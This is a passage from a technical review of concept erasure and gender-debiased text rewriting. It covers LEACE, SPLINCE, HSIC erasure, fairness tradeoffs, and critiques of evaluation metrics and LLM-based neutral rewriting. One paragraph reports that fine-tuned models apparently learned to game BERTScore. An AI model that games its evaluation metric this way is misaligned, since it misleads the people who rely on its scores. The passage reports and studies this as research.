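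A finite list of comparisons is enough if the embedding only needs protection against a limited family of classifiers. For an embedding of 768 numbers, if the groups have the same average for each number, they also have the same average for every linear function of the embedding.

### What linear erasure guarantees

LEACE makes these averages equal, which is why it works against linear classifiers. For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's average vector. If all groups have the same average vector, the predictor gives the same output at that vector for every group, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

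Many transformations would make the averages equal. *LEACE* derives the one that moves the embeddings least, as measured by the mean squared distance from the originals, among all transformations that multiply the vector by a matrix and add a constant. For an attribute with two values, and provided that the covariance matrix Σ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

ẑ = z − δ × [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

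Here δ is the difference between the two groups' average embeddings, μ is the overall average, and Σ describes how the numbers in the embedding vary together. The fraction is a single number that sets how much of δ to subtract from this embedding.

Using Σ lets LEACE preserve content that a simpler projection would destroy. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The second is a content value, e, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first is e + 1 for the half of the sentences that mention a woman and e − 1 for the rest, so the groups differ only in the average of the first number. Setting that number to zero would make the averages equal, but would also delete its copy of e. LEACE turns the embedding into (e, e), because it uses the second number to estimate how much of the first is content. The mean squared distance moved is 1, compared with 2 when the first number is set to zero.

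The method requires neither gradient training nor a classifier to train against. However, it needs attribute labels to estimate the averages, and its guarantee applies to new sentences only to the extent that they have the same averages. The guarantee also covers only linear predictors. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting against every nonlinear classifier is intractable without destroying content, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

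LEACE does not know which content matters for a later task. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add that information in SPLINCE, which an earlier version of their work calls SPLICE. Their transformation multiplies a centred embedding by a matrix P that meets two constraints:

P Σ_zS = 0 and P Σ_zY = Σ_zY

Σ_zS contains the covariances between the embedding and the attribute, and Σ_zY contains those between the embedding and the task label, Y. The first constraint gives the same linear guarantee as LEACE, and the second leaves the task covariances unchanged. Among the matrices that meet both constraints, SPLINCE uses the one that moves the embeddings least.

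The two constraints are compatible only if the attribute and the task share no direction. Suppose the task is to tell nurses from surgeons. If the difference between the average nurse and the average surgeon points the same way as the difference between the average woman and the average man, no matrix can delete one and keep the other.

Even when both constraints hold, SPLINCE may bring no benefit over LEACE. Holsteg and colleagues prove that a new linear classifier fitted to the transformed embeddings makes the same predictions with either method, provided it is fitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and its loss has a single minimum. Both methods delete the same directions, and the new classifier can compensate for any difference in how they rearrange the rest. The choice matters when the classifier is regularised or is not retrained after the erasure. Tokpo and Calders's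 Token Decoder is in the second case because it learns from z and then receives ẑ without further training.

Protection against nonlinear classifiers requires a stronger measure than covariance. Akbari and colleagues use HSIC, which measures whether some function of the vector has nonzero covariance with some function of the attribute. In the earlier example of two groups that both average zero, the square of the number covaries with the group. If no such pair of functions exists in a rich enough family, HSIC is zero and the vector is independent of the attribute.

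With a finite sample, however, some sufficiently complicated function will always show an apparent connection between the embedding and the attribute, so Akbari and colleagues restrict the search to smooth functions. A low HSIC on a sample is therefore evidence of independence, not proof. Earlier kernel methods transformed the embedding with one fixed set of nonlinear functions and then erased the attribute linearly, so classifiers that use other functions could still recover it.

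### Rebuilding the original from the erased vector

Independence takes care of the attribute but not of the content. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, combine it with a content term that does not reward keeping the attribute. A decoder receives the erased vector together with the true value of the attribute and tries to rebuild the original embedding. Their loss is

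L = average ‖z − dec(ẑ, S)‖² + λ HSIC(ẑ, S)

They assume that each original embedding is determined by two things, the attribute S and all the other content, U, and that different combinations of S and U never produce the same embedding. They also assume that U and S are independent. Their theorem says that if the decoder rebuilds z perfectly and ẑ is independent of S, then

I(z; ẑ) = H(z | S) = H(U)

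The erased vector then contains as much information as all the content other than the attribute. The proof has three steps:

1. The encoder computes ẑ from z alone, so once z is known, S adds nothing about ẑ. Therefore I(z; ẑ) equals I((z, S); ẑ), which splits into I(S; ẑ) + I(z; ẑ | S).
2. The first part is zero because ẑ is independent of S. The second equals H(z | S) − H(z | ẑ, S).
3. The last term is zero because ẑ and S together determine z. This leaves H(z | S), and once S is fixed, only U can vary.

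No other vector computed from z and independent of S can contain more information about z, because H(z | ẑ, S) cannot be negative.

In the worked example, an encoder could map both the gendered sentence, (0.8, 0.6), and the neutral one, (1, 0), to (1, 0). Given the label "gendered", the decoder would return (0.8, 0.6), and given "neutral", it would return (1, 0). The reconstruction loss would be zero for both, and no classifier could tell the two erased vectors apart. Tokpo and Calders's content loss would be 0.04 for the same change to the gendered sentence. The reconstruction loss does not itself favor removing gender, since leaving z unchanged would also give a loss of zero. But removing gender no longer increases the loss, so the independence term can remove it unopposed.

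In this theorem, "keeping all other information" means that a decoder can recover it when also given the attribute. Suppose half of the sentences are about school and half about work, half are by women and half by men, and topic is independent of gender. An encoder could output 1 for sentences by women about work and by men about school, and 0 for the rest. This output is independent of gender. Anyone who knows the gender can recover the topic from it, but without the gender it reveals nothing about the topic. Gupta and colleagues point out the same possibility for their own content term. Simai and colleagues rule out such cases with a further assumption, which they need for changing an embedding from one attribute value to another. For content with discrete values, it is enough that no two values are equally likely.

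The theorem applies to vectors that meet its conditions, which training may not produce. Simai and colleagues also show that when reconstruction is imperfect, with a mean squared error of ε, one can recover U from ẑ and S with a mean squared error of at most L²ε, where L limits how much a small change in the embedding can affect the recovered content. This bound covers only the content that survives, so a low reconstruction error is no evidence that the attribute has been removed.

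The assumption that U and S are independent is the hardest to satisfy with real text. In biographies, for example, occupation is part of the content and is correlated with gender. Without the assumption, the same proof gives H(U | S) instead of H(U). H(U | S) is lower by the mutual information between content and attribute.

Simai and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which U consisted of three numbers. They made a four-valued attribute depend on the first number and varied the strength of that dependence from none to complete. At every strength, a new classifier stayed near chance at predicting the attribute from ẑ, and the other two numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The first number became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew, so the method lost mainly content tied to the attribute.

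Gupta and colleagues reached a similar content term for the case where the task label is known. They maximise I(Y; ẑ | S), the information ẑ adds about the task label Y once the attribute S is known. The usual term, I(Y; ẑ), also includes information about the attribute when the task and the attribute are correlated, so keeping task information conflicts more than it needs to with removing the attribute. On census data, the conditional term sharply reduced the difference between the groups' selection rates with only a slight loss of accuracy, whereas the usual term lost more accuracy for the same reduction.

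### The cost that no objective can avoid

Some loss remains however one writes the content term. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower limit for predictions with two possible outcomes. If a classifier gives the positive label to the same share of both groups, then

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |base rate 0 − base rate 1|

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the positive label. The limit applies to every classifier that uses an embedding independent of the group, because such a classifier predicts the positive label for the same share of each group.

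Suppose a set of biographies covers only nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. Let the classifier label the same share r of each group as nurses. It must then mislabel at least |0.8 − r| of the women and at least |0.2 − r| of the men. These two minimums add up to at least 0.6 for any r, so at least one group has an error rate of 30% or more, even if the original biographies stated every occupation explicitly.

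The limit applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, so the errors can fall mostly or entirely on one group. The classifier could label every woman correctly but mislabel 60% of the men, calling them nurses when they are surgeons. If men made up only a tenth of the data, the overall error would be 6%, which would hide the high error rate among men.

The same tradeoff can be expressed in terms of mutual information. With equal numbers of women and men in this example, an embedding that determines the occupation must contain at least 0.19 of the 0.69 nats of information about gender. This minimum would be zero if occupation and gender were independent. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) notes that one could then remove all information about the attribute without losing any about the task.

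A stricter definition of fairness removes more content. Matsui Smola and Smola consider features that are independent of the group and also have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. In the example, the second condition means that female and male nurses have the same chance, t, of being labelled nurses, and female and male surgeons have the same chance, f, of being mislabelled as nurses. The classifier then labels 0.8t + 0.2f of the women and 0.2t + 0.8f of the men as nurses. These shares differ by 0.6(t − f), and the first condition requires them to be equal, so t = f and the label carries no information about anyone's occupation.

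Both results allow for partial removal. In Zhao and Gordon's approximate version, any remaining difference between the shares of positive labels is subtracted from the minimum sum of errors. Allowing a difference of 0.2 in the example lowers that minimum from 0.6 to 0.4.

Actual methods can lose much more than the limits require. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on census data to predict whether people earned at least $50,000 a year, with a co-trained adversary trying to infer their gender. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a gap of 0.197. Without the adversary, the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners differed by 0.189, and the error rates for the two groups summed to 0.275. With a weight of 5 on the adversary's loss, the difference fell to 0.032 and the summed error rose to 0.295. Raising the weight to 50 reduced the difference only to 0.028 but increased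 the summed error to 0.360. The lower limit on that sum was 0.169, so the correlation between income and gender does not explain the increase. Matsui Smola and Smola compared three kinds of fair encoder with their own limit on three datasets, and most of the results fell well short of the predictive signal that the limit allowed.

An encoder can satisfy a frozen classifier without being subject to these limits, because Tokpo and Calders's bias loss does not require the embedding to be independent of the attribute. If such an encoder loses content without making the attribute hard to predict, the content loss comes from the objective or the training, and a correlation between content and attribute does not explain it.

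## What the original rewriting experiments measured

Tokpo and Calders scored the sentences their system generated, not the debiased embeddings used to generate them. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of what the dual objective removes from ẑ and how much content is lost as a result. They are also old, since the experiments date from 2022 and the comparison systems from 2017 to 2019.

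### Two tasks and three scores

The task on the Jigsaw comments was to rewrite sentences that refer to a man or a woman as neutral ones. The task on the Yelp reviews was to rewrite women's sentences to look like men's. Tokpo and Calders chose that direction arbitrarily. They trained on about 32,000 gendered and 92,000 neutral Jigsaw sentences, and on 100,000 Yelp sentences by each gender. Each test set had about 1,000 sentences to rewrite.

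The Jigsaw labels fit single sentences poorly because raters labelled whole comments, which Tokpo and Calders then split into sentences. If one sentence of a comment mentions a woman and the next is about the weather, both would go into the gendered class, which their table of datasets calls "Sexist".

Four of the six systems that Tokpo and Calders compared with their own also replace words. Delete-Only removes words that are unusually frequent in the original style, and a neural network fills in the rest of the sentence. Delete-and-Retrieve also gives the network words from a similar sentence in the target style. B-GST and G-GST are later versions of these two that use a language model's attention weights to find the words to remove and GPT to write the new sentence. The other two systems, CAE (a cross-aligned autoencoder) and BST (the back-translation system of Prabhumoye and colleagues),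 compress the whole sentence into a vector and write a new sentence from it. Tokpo and Calders ran BST only on Yelp.

They gave each system three scores:

- **Transfer** is the percentage of outputs that a BERT classifier assigns to the target style. This judging classifier is separate from the ones used in training.
- **Content** is the cosine similarity between the SBERT embeddings of the input and the output, multiplied by 100.
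- **Perplexity** measures fluency with a simple language model that predicts each word from the four before it.

The formula for perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(wordᵢ | previous four words))

where n is the number of words. A perplexity of 77 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 77 equally likely words. Lower values are better.

### The results

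| System | Jigsaw content | Jigsaw perplexity | Jigsaw transfer | Yelp content | Yelp perplexity | Yelp transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited input | 100.00 | 12.51 | 0.08% | 100.00 | 11.39 | 17.80% |
| Delete-Only | 97.47 | 363.64 | 92.30% | 98.70 | 41.03 | 33.79% |
| Delete-and-Retrieve | 97.50 | 242.33 | 71.70% | 98.25 | 57.73 | 30.90% |
| B-GST | 96.73 | 1166.4 | 10.10% | 95.94 | 141.81 | 23.90% |
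| G-GST | 99.11 | 621.50 | 38.80% | 97.28 | 70.24 | 21.00% |
| CAE | 95.60 | 795.58 | 83.70% | 98.48 | 43.78 | 32.09% |
| BST | – | – | – | 95.49 | 63.33 | 68.80% |
| Tokpo and Calders | 99.71 | 76.75 | 88.10% | 99.05 | 45.17 | 43.20% |

On Jigsaw, Tokpo and Calders's system had the best content score, by far the best perplexity, and the second-highest transfer score, after Delete-Only. On Yelp it again had the best content score, but BST had a much higher transfer score, and Delete-Only and CAE were slightly more fluent.

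On Yelp, the judging classifier labeled 17.80% of the women's sentences as men's before any rewriting. The system's rewriting raised that share by about 25 percentage points, while G-GST's raised it by only about three. The 0.08% given for unedited Jigsaw input would be less than one sentence in 1,000, so it may be a misprint for 8%.

Tokpo and Calders observe that systems that do very well on one measure tend to fall short on another, and they take this as confirmation of a general trade-off between transfer and content. Their table is weak evidence for it. Across the six systems on Jigsaw, the correlation between content and transfer is only 0.06. Across the seven on Yelp it is −0.32, but it becomes +0.82 when BST is excluded. Some systems are simply worse than others, such as B-GST, which is close to the bottom on both measures. Showing a trade-off would require varying how strongly one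 system favours neutrality and measuring the effect on its content score.

### What happens without the latent vector

The closest experiment to such a test is an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what they contributed. Tokpo and Calders first removed ẑ, leaving the decoder with only the vectors at the masked positions. They then also removed the classifier loss used to train the decoder.

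| Version | Jigsaw content | Jigsaw perplexity | Jigsaw transfer | Yelp content | Yelp perplexity | Yelp transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.71 | 76.75 | 88.10% | 99.05 | 45.17 | 43.20% |
| Without ẑ | 99.69 | 98.87 | 93.44% | 96.62 | 45.72 | 84.20% |
| Without ẑ or the decoder's classifier loss | 99.70 | 98.68 | 93.44% | 96.89 | 41.84 | 41.00% |

On Jigsaw, adding ẑ raised the content score negligibly, from 99.69 to 99.71, and lowered transfer from 93.44% to 88.10%. With about 1,000 test sentences, the standard error of the drop in transfer is roughly 1.3 points, so the choice of sentences is unlikely to explain the drop. Variation between training runs might explain it, since Tokpo and Calders report only one figure per version. Adding ẑ clearly improved fluency, lowering perplexity from 98.87 to 76.75.

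The decoder's classifier loss made no difference to transfer on Jigsaw. Masking the gendered words and filling the gaps with a decoder trained only on neutral text was apparently enough. In that setting, the bias loss on ẑ could only limit the gender information that ẑ reintroduced, not make the output more neutral than it would have been without ẑ.

The effects were much larger on Yelp. Adding ẑ raised content from 96.62 to 99.05 but cut transfer from 84.20% to 43.20%. The full system's transfer was only 2.2 points above that of the version with neither ẑ nor the classifier loss, so adding ẑ cancelled almost all of the gain from the classifier loss.

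Much of that gain was worthless because, as Tokpo and Calders explain in an earlier version of the paper, the system without ẑ mostly replaced words typical of women with "pistol". The judging classifier then labelled the review as written by a man, but little of the meaning was left. The samples in the published version don't quite match this account. "I did not buy extra insurance!" becomes "I did not buy the pistol!" when both ẑ and the classifier loss are removed, whereas removing only ẑ produces "life insurance". Tokpo and Calders do not explain the discrepancy.

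ẑ could have lowered transfer in at least two ways. It may have supplied enough of the original meaning to keep the decoder from writing "pistol", in which case the lower transfer was harmless. Or it may still have contained traces of the author's gender, which pushed the decoder back towards words typical of women. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations because it removes the whole vector, not just the bias loss that was meant to remove those traces.

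A more informative experiment would have kept the vector and trained it without the bias loss, by setting λ to 0. A fall in transfer from 43.20% to 20%, for example, would have shown that the bias loss helped, while no change would have shown that it contributed nothing to the output. Tokpo and Calders report results only for λ = 0.5, although they say that users can adjust the weights to favour whichever measure they care about. They also did not train a new classifier on ẑ to test whether it still encoded gender.

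### What the sample outputs show

The published samples contain errors that don't show up in the averages. On Yelp, the full system changed "worth the extra money to stay here" to "worth the damn money to eat here". Replacing "stay" with "eat" turns what is probably a hotel review into a restaurant review. The system replaces only the words that LIME flags, so the classifier must have associated "stay" with women. That association may be real in this dataset, but a man can also write about staying at a hotel, and the task didn't require changing the subject of the review.

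In another review, "my boyfriend ordered a beer" became "my wife ordered a beer". This makes the author look like a man, if one assumes the couple is heterosexual, but it also changes the relationship from dating to marriage, which "girlfriend" would have avoided.

In a more troubling Jigsaw sample from the ablation, the original comment says that an article disparaging women as idiots would lead to a protest. The full system replaced "women" with "them", which is neutral but vague. Both versions without ẑ replaced it with "muslims". This is a success by the standard of the Jigsaw gender labels, because the sentence no longer mentions a gender. The comment is now about a different group, yet the full system's average content scores differ from those of the other two versions by at most 0.02.

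Tokpo and Calders presumably chose the samples to illustrate particular points, so the samples don't show how common such errors are. They left evaluation by human readers to future work.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The judging classifier is itself often wrong. The earlier version of the paper puts its accuracy at 85% on Jigsaw and 80% on Yelp. Suppose that it is equally accurate on both classes and does as well on rewritten sentences as on real ones. If p is the share of outputs that really are in the target style and a is the classifier's accuracy, then

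observed transfer = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

For the full system on Yelp, an observed transfer of 43.20% gives p ≈ 39%, which is close to the observed figure. But the version without ẑ, at 84.20%, gives p ≈ 107%, and the full system on Jigsaw, at 88.10%, gives about 104%. Both are impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. One possibility is that the outputs are easier to classify than real sentences, as one would expect of reviews that repeatedly use the word "pistol". A classifier would then score them higher than reviews that men actually wrote. When transfer is this high, a few extra points do not indicate a better rewrite.

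The judging classifier also has the same architecture as the classifiers used in training and learned from the same kind of labels, so it may miss the same biases even though it is a new classifier.

The content scores hardly vary, which is a different problem. Every system scored above 95, including B-GST on Jigsaw, whose perplexity of 1,166 suggests its output was barely English. Tokpo and Calders don't report what two unrelated sentences from the same dataset would score, so we can't tell whether 96.62 is good or poor. Tokpo and Calders call it significantly low because the system changes only a few words in each sentence.

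The content score may also favour their own system. It compares SBERT embeddings, and the encoder that produces ẑ started from SBERT's weights. The decoder therefore receives information in much the same form as that used to compute the score, an advantage the other systems lacked. Nobody has measured the size of this advantage.

Like the content loss used in training, the content score also penalises the changes that the task requires, as well as errors. The evaluation therefore cannot reveal the harm that this defect does.

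The perplexity scores may also have a smaller flaw. Tokpo and Calders trained the language model on "the respective datasets" and do not say whether these included the test sentences. If so, systems that copy most of the input would have an unfair advantage.

### Whether automatic scores agree with readers

Later studies have compared scores like these with human ratings. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

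Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, studied rewrites that change a text's sentiment or remove toxic language. For English, these were the correlations with human ratings:

| What readers rated | Automatic score | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Cosine similarity | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Content | GPT-4's rating | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Style | Classifier's verdict | 0.51 | 0.36 |
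| Style | GPT-4's rating | 0.92 | 0.74 |

Of the two tasks, removing toxic language is more like removing gendered wording, and both older measures did poorly on it. GPT-4 was much better at judging style but only moderately good at judging content, and on the sentiment task it judged content less well than cosine similarity did. Perplexity from GPT-2, a stronger language model than the one Tokpo and Calders used, also had only a limited correlation with human ratings of fluency.

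Such correlations depend heavily on which rewrites go into the test. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, suspected that cosine similarity looks better than it is because, in the output of real systems, good rewrites happen to resemble the original and bad ones don't. To check, they built a 500-example test set without this pattern. For each original sentence, they made one rewrite that changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and another that stays close to the original wording but contains a deliberate error. One original reads "President of China lunches with Brazilian President". In the rewrite with the error, the Chinese president enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady.

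Three people rated every rewrite, and their ratings agreed well. The correlations with those ratings were very different from the ones on ordinary system output:

| Content score | Output of real systems | Test set with deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore (similarity of token embeddings) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
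| Llama 3 70B, asked to rate content | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The language model did well on both because its prompt stated the intended change of style. Pauli and colleagues conclude that a content score must take the intended change into account. The 0.01 for cosine similarity is close to a worst case, since they designed the test to separate similar wording from similar meaning. The measure may still be useful on ordinary output.

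But Tokpo and Calders's system tends to produce this difficult kind of rewrite, leaving most of the sentence alone and replacing a word or two. Changing "stay" to "eat" alters the meaning, much as changing "president" to "first lady" does. Their high content scores are good evidence that the system copies most of the input, but not that the words it changes keep their meaning.

### Neutral rewriting with language models

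In most current work on neutral rewriting, researchers ask a large language model to rewrite the sentence, or fine-tune one on pairs of gendered and neutral sentences. These methods use neither masks nor a frozen bias classifier. Such pairs were scarce when Tokpo and Calders built their system, but language models can now generate them in large numbers.

The most thorough comparison is for Italian, which is harder to rewrite neutrally than English. In "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati" (all the senators have been informed), nearly every word is grammatically masculine. Making it neutral requires restructuring the sentence, for example as "every member of the Senate has received the information". In *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) gave 750 such sentences to a range of models. A language model judged whether each output was neutral, and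 BERTScore measured how much of the meaning remained.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, neutralised 89.07% of the sentences with a BERTScore of 93.21 out of 100. Neutral versions by professional writers averaged 93.34, so by this measure GPT-4.1's versions were about as close to the originals as the writers' were. This is weaker evidence that the facts survived, because BERTScore detected deliberate errors poorly in Pauli and colleagues' test.

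Smaller models mostly failed by changing too little. Several of the Qwen3 models had high BERTScores because they left the gendered sentence almost untouched. The unedited input likewise had a content score of 100 in Tokpo and Calders's table, so a content score means little without a measure of neutrality.

Piergentili and colleagues also fine-tuned six smaller models on each of two training sets. One had 162,778 pairs of gendered and neutral sentences. The other had only the half of those pairs with the highest BERTScores, on the theory that pairs with closer meanings would teach the models to preserve content. Training on the full set improved neutrality more, and four of the six models overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model without fine-tuning, but they also started to add unrelated content. Training on the filtered set kept meaning within the human range, but neutrality improved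 much less, and in two models it got worse.

Piergentili and colleagues see this as a trade-off between neutrality and similarity to the original. It resembles the conflict between Tokpo and Calders's two losses, because both studies measure content by closeness to the gendered sentence, with closer counted as better. The filtered set was also half the size of the unfiltered one, which could have affected the comparison between them. Testing a random half of the unfiltered set would have shown whether it did.

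They also suspect that the models trained on the filtered set learned to game BERTScore. The rank correlation between BERTScore and a second similarity measure, BARTScore, was 0.907 for the outputs of the models trained on all the pairs, but 0.679 for those of the models trained on the filtered set. Gaming would explain the drop, but so would the narrower range of scores, because small disagreements change the order more when all the outputs score almost the same.

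Results for Italian vary widely with the model and the text. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), a community benchmark, finds that smaller models do poorly at inclusive writing. Larger ones sometimes produce inclusive text but often use the same device every time, such as adding the word "persona". On one test set, 46% of the translations were fully inclusive, but on another only 6% were inclusive and 82% were gendered.

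In *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026) fine-tuned a language model for a shared task on rewriting gendered English sentences. A language model judged the rewrites, and human experts spot-checked its verdicts. The system came third of nine teams with 80% overall, and it scored exactly 80% on each of the three criteria: removing assumptions about gender, using neutral terms, and preserving meaning and fluency. The identical scores suggest that the judge distinguished only coarsely between the criteria.

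In a separate task, the same team had a model reply to sexist statements, and steered its internal activations instead of fine-tuning it. Given "Boys are careless", the model replied that people of all gender identities "lack awareness and responsibility", which removes the gendered word but extends the insult to everyone.

Language models can also change too much of a sentence. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to neutralise sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as biased because of opinionated wording, not gender. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. It added or removed about 14 words per sentence, compared with about four for the editors.

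Unlike Tokpo and Calders's experiments, these run the same model under instructions of different strictness. In the "critique" rows below, GPT-4 first explained what was wrong with the sentence and then revised it.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Share of the editors' removals that it also made | Share of its removals that the editors also made |
|---|---|---|
| Critique first, no limit on changes | 89% | 29% |
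| Critique first, change only what is necessary | 82% | 36% |
| Rewrite directly, no limit on changes | 77% | 37% |
| Rewrite directly, change only what is necessary | 67% | 47% |

The more restrained GPT-4 was, the more of the editors' removals it missed. This trade-off within one model depends on treating the editors' choices as correct, but when 147 ordinary readers compared rewrites without knowing who had made them, they chose GPT-4's as the more neutral about 70% of the time. They also judged that about 40% of the rewrites had removed more information than neutrality required, with nearly the same share for GPT-4 and the human editors.

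A model can get a high content score by changing nothing, so some evaluations now penalise copying. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), which also tests neutral rewriting of Wikipedia text, a language model scores content preservation separately from whether the bias has gone. Any rewrite that is more than 98% identical to the original, character by character, fails automatically. This rule would also fail a correct edit that only deleted "noted" from a 350-character sentence.

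Human ratings of gender rewriting are still rare. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) provides some for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The researchers asked the models to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form, with and without the neurons associated with the other two forms switched off. Two annotators then checked a sample of 200 rewrites.

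| | Kept the overall idea (annotator 1 / annotator 2) | Had the intended gender (annotator 1 / annotator 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 98.0% / 93.4% | 85.4% / 86.9% |
| Prompt with neurons switched off | 100.0% / 85.9% | 99.0% / 94.4% |

With a plain prompt, even small models kept the meaning of most sentences and produced the intended gender in more than five out of six cases. The sentences were easier than real comments because language models had written many of them to contain clear gender markers.

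Switching off neurons made the gender more reliable, but the two annotators disagreed about its effect on content. The first found that it preserved meaning slightly better than the prompt alone, while the second found that it did clearly worse. You et al. attribute the disagreement to subjective judgements about when a change of gender, and the rephrasing that comes with it, alters what a sentence means.

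## Whether a new classifier can still find the bias

Tokpo and Calders did not train a new classifier (a probe) to predict the attribute from the finished debiased vectors. The closest evidence comes from other systems that use a classifier to change a vector. Some also freeze the classifier, but researchers have probed the ones with co-trained adversaries far more thoroughly.

### Editing a vector with a frozen classifier

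Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, turn positive reviews into negative ones and negative reviews into positive ones. They train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a sentence into 256 numbers and rebuilds the sentence from them. They separately train a small classifier to predict the sentiment from those numbers. Neither model changes after that. To rewrite a review, Wang and colleagues change the vector itself:

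z* = z − w ∇L(C(z), y′)

Here C(z) is the classifier's output, y′ is the target label, L is the cross-entropy loss and w sets the size of the step. The search works like this:

1. Take a step from z with the smallest available w.
2. Stop if the classifier's output is close enough to the target label. Otherwise reduce w by a fixed factor and take another step from the new vector.
3. If a set number of steps does not reach the target, return to z and start again with a larger w.
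4. Decode the final vector into a sentence.

There is no loss term for preserving content, so the result stays near z only because the search tries small steps first. Tokpo and Calders's encoder learns to produce the changed vector in one pass instead of searching separately for each sentence. In both systems, however, the direction of the change comes from a frozen classifier.

On Yelp reviews, a separate text classifier judged that 95.4% of the rewrites had the target sentiment, and their BLEU score against human rewrites was 24.6. Both figures were the best of nine systems. Human raters also scored the system highest, but gave it only 3.6 for sentiment, 3.5 for content and 3.8 for fluency on a scale of 1 to 5. Classifiers and people can disagree much more than this. The back-translation system of Prabhumoye and colleagues scored 93.4% with the classifier, but raters gave it 2.0 for sentiment,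 the lowest of the nine.

Wang and colleagues also varied the step size w for single sentences. With w = 1, "really good service and food" came out unchanged. With w = 3 it became "very good food but service is terrible!", and with w = 6 it became "very terrible service and food!" A vector can therefore move some distance before the decoded sentence changes.

### When an edit becomes an attack

*Gradient-guided Unsupervised Text Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning* (Fan, Li and Wei, 2022) raises an objection based on that gap between vector and sentence. Following a classifier's gradient is also the standard way to attack it, by finding a small change to the input that produces a wrong label. The search may therefore end with a vector that the classifier labels positive but that still decodes to the same negative sentence.

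Such changes can be very small because their effects add up across the many numbers in a vector. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 256 numbers a weight of +0.5 or −0.5. Adding 0.05 to each number with a positive weight and subtracting 0.05 from each with a negative weight raises the classifier's score by 256 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 6.4. That is enough to raise the probability of "positive" from 4% to 96%.

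Fan and colleagues measure this weakness by looking at edits that leave the decoded sentence unchanged. If the predicted label also stays the same, they count the edit as "Keep", and if the label flips, they count it as "Attack". The classifier's robustness is

Keep / (Keep + Attack)

Very small edits would give almost any classifier a score near 1, so they compare classifiers at equal rates of changed sentences.

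Their remedy is a classifier that works by comparison. It takes ten random sentences with the target sentiment and ten with the opposite one, and measures how similar the edited vector is to each. The search then lowers

L = −Σ sim(f(z), f(z⁺)) + Σ sim(f(z), f(z⁻))

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the vectors of the sentences with the target and the opposite sentiment, f extracts the features that matter for sentiment, and sim is cosine similarity. An edit has to bring the vector closer to a varied set of real examples, which should be harder to do by accident than crossing one fixed boundary. Fan and colleagues also retrain the autoencoder so that sentences with similar content get similar vectors. They tested the two changes separately on Yelp:

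| Version | Target sentiment | BLEU against human rewrites | BLEU against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' design, rerun | 88.2% | 9.61 | 29.14 |
| With the comparison classifier | 89.3% | 9.77 | 28.87 |
| With the new autoencoder | 90.9% | 9.26 | 24.94 |
| With both | 91.0% | 12.21 | 34.45 |

The comparison classifier raised transfer by 1.1 points on its own but by only 0.1 when added to the new autoencoder. With the autoencoder, it mostly improved content preservation, raising both BLEU scores substantially. Each of these results comes from a single setting. When Fan and colleagues varied the size of the edits, the comparison classifier did best at high rates of transfer and slightly worse than the ordinary one at low rates. They also found it more robust by their own measure, and human raters preferred the full system to the rerun for both sentiment (3.85 against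 3.37) and content (3.61 against 3.23).

The rerun had a BLEU of 9.61, far below the original 24.6. Part of the difference must come from how Fan and colleagues calculated BLEU, because the five older systems that appear in both papers also lost 20% to 25% of their scores. Wang and colleagues' system lost 61%, and nothing in either paper explains the rest of that drop.

The attack objection also applies to Tokpo and Calders's method. Their encoder has to find changes that work across a whole training set, which rules out tricks that depend on one sentence, but it could still exploit a weakness that all the vectors share. A comparison-based Bias Detector might make this harder, but it would still have the limits of any fixed test.

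Neither Wang and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues report training a probe on the edited vectors. Wang and colleagues plotted the edited vectors and found that larger steps separated the positive and negative texts more clearly than in the original vectors. That suits a system meant to swap sentiments, but it would be a failure for debiasing, because anyone who knew about the swap could recover the original label by reversing the new one.

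### How gradient reversal works

Co-trained adversaries usually rely on a technique from image recognition. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted a network trained on labelled synthetic images to work on real photographs, so they trained its features to reveal as little as possible about which set an image came from. Debiasing researchers use the same technique to hide an attribute such as gender instead of the image's source.

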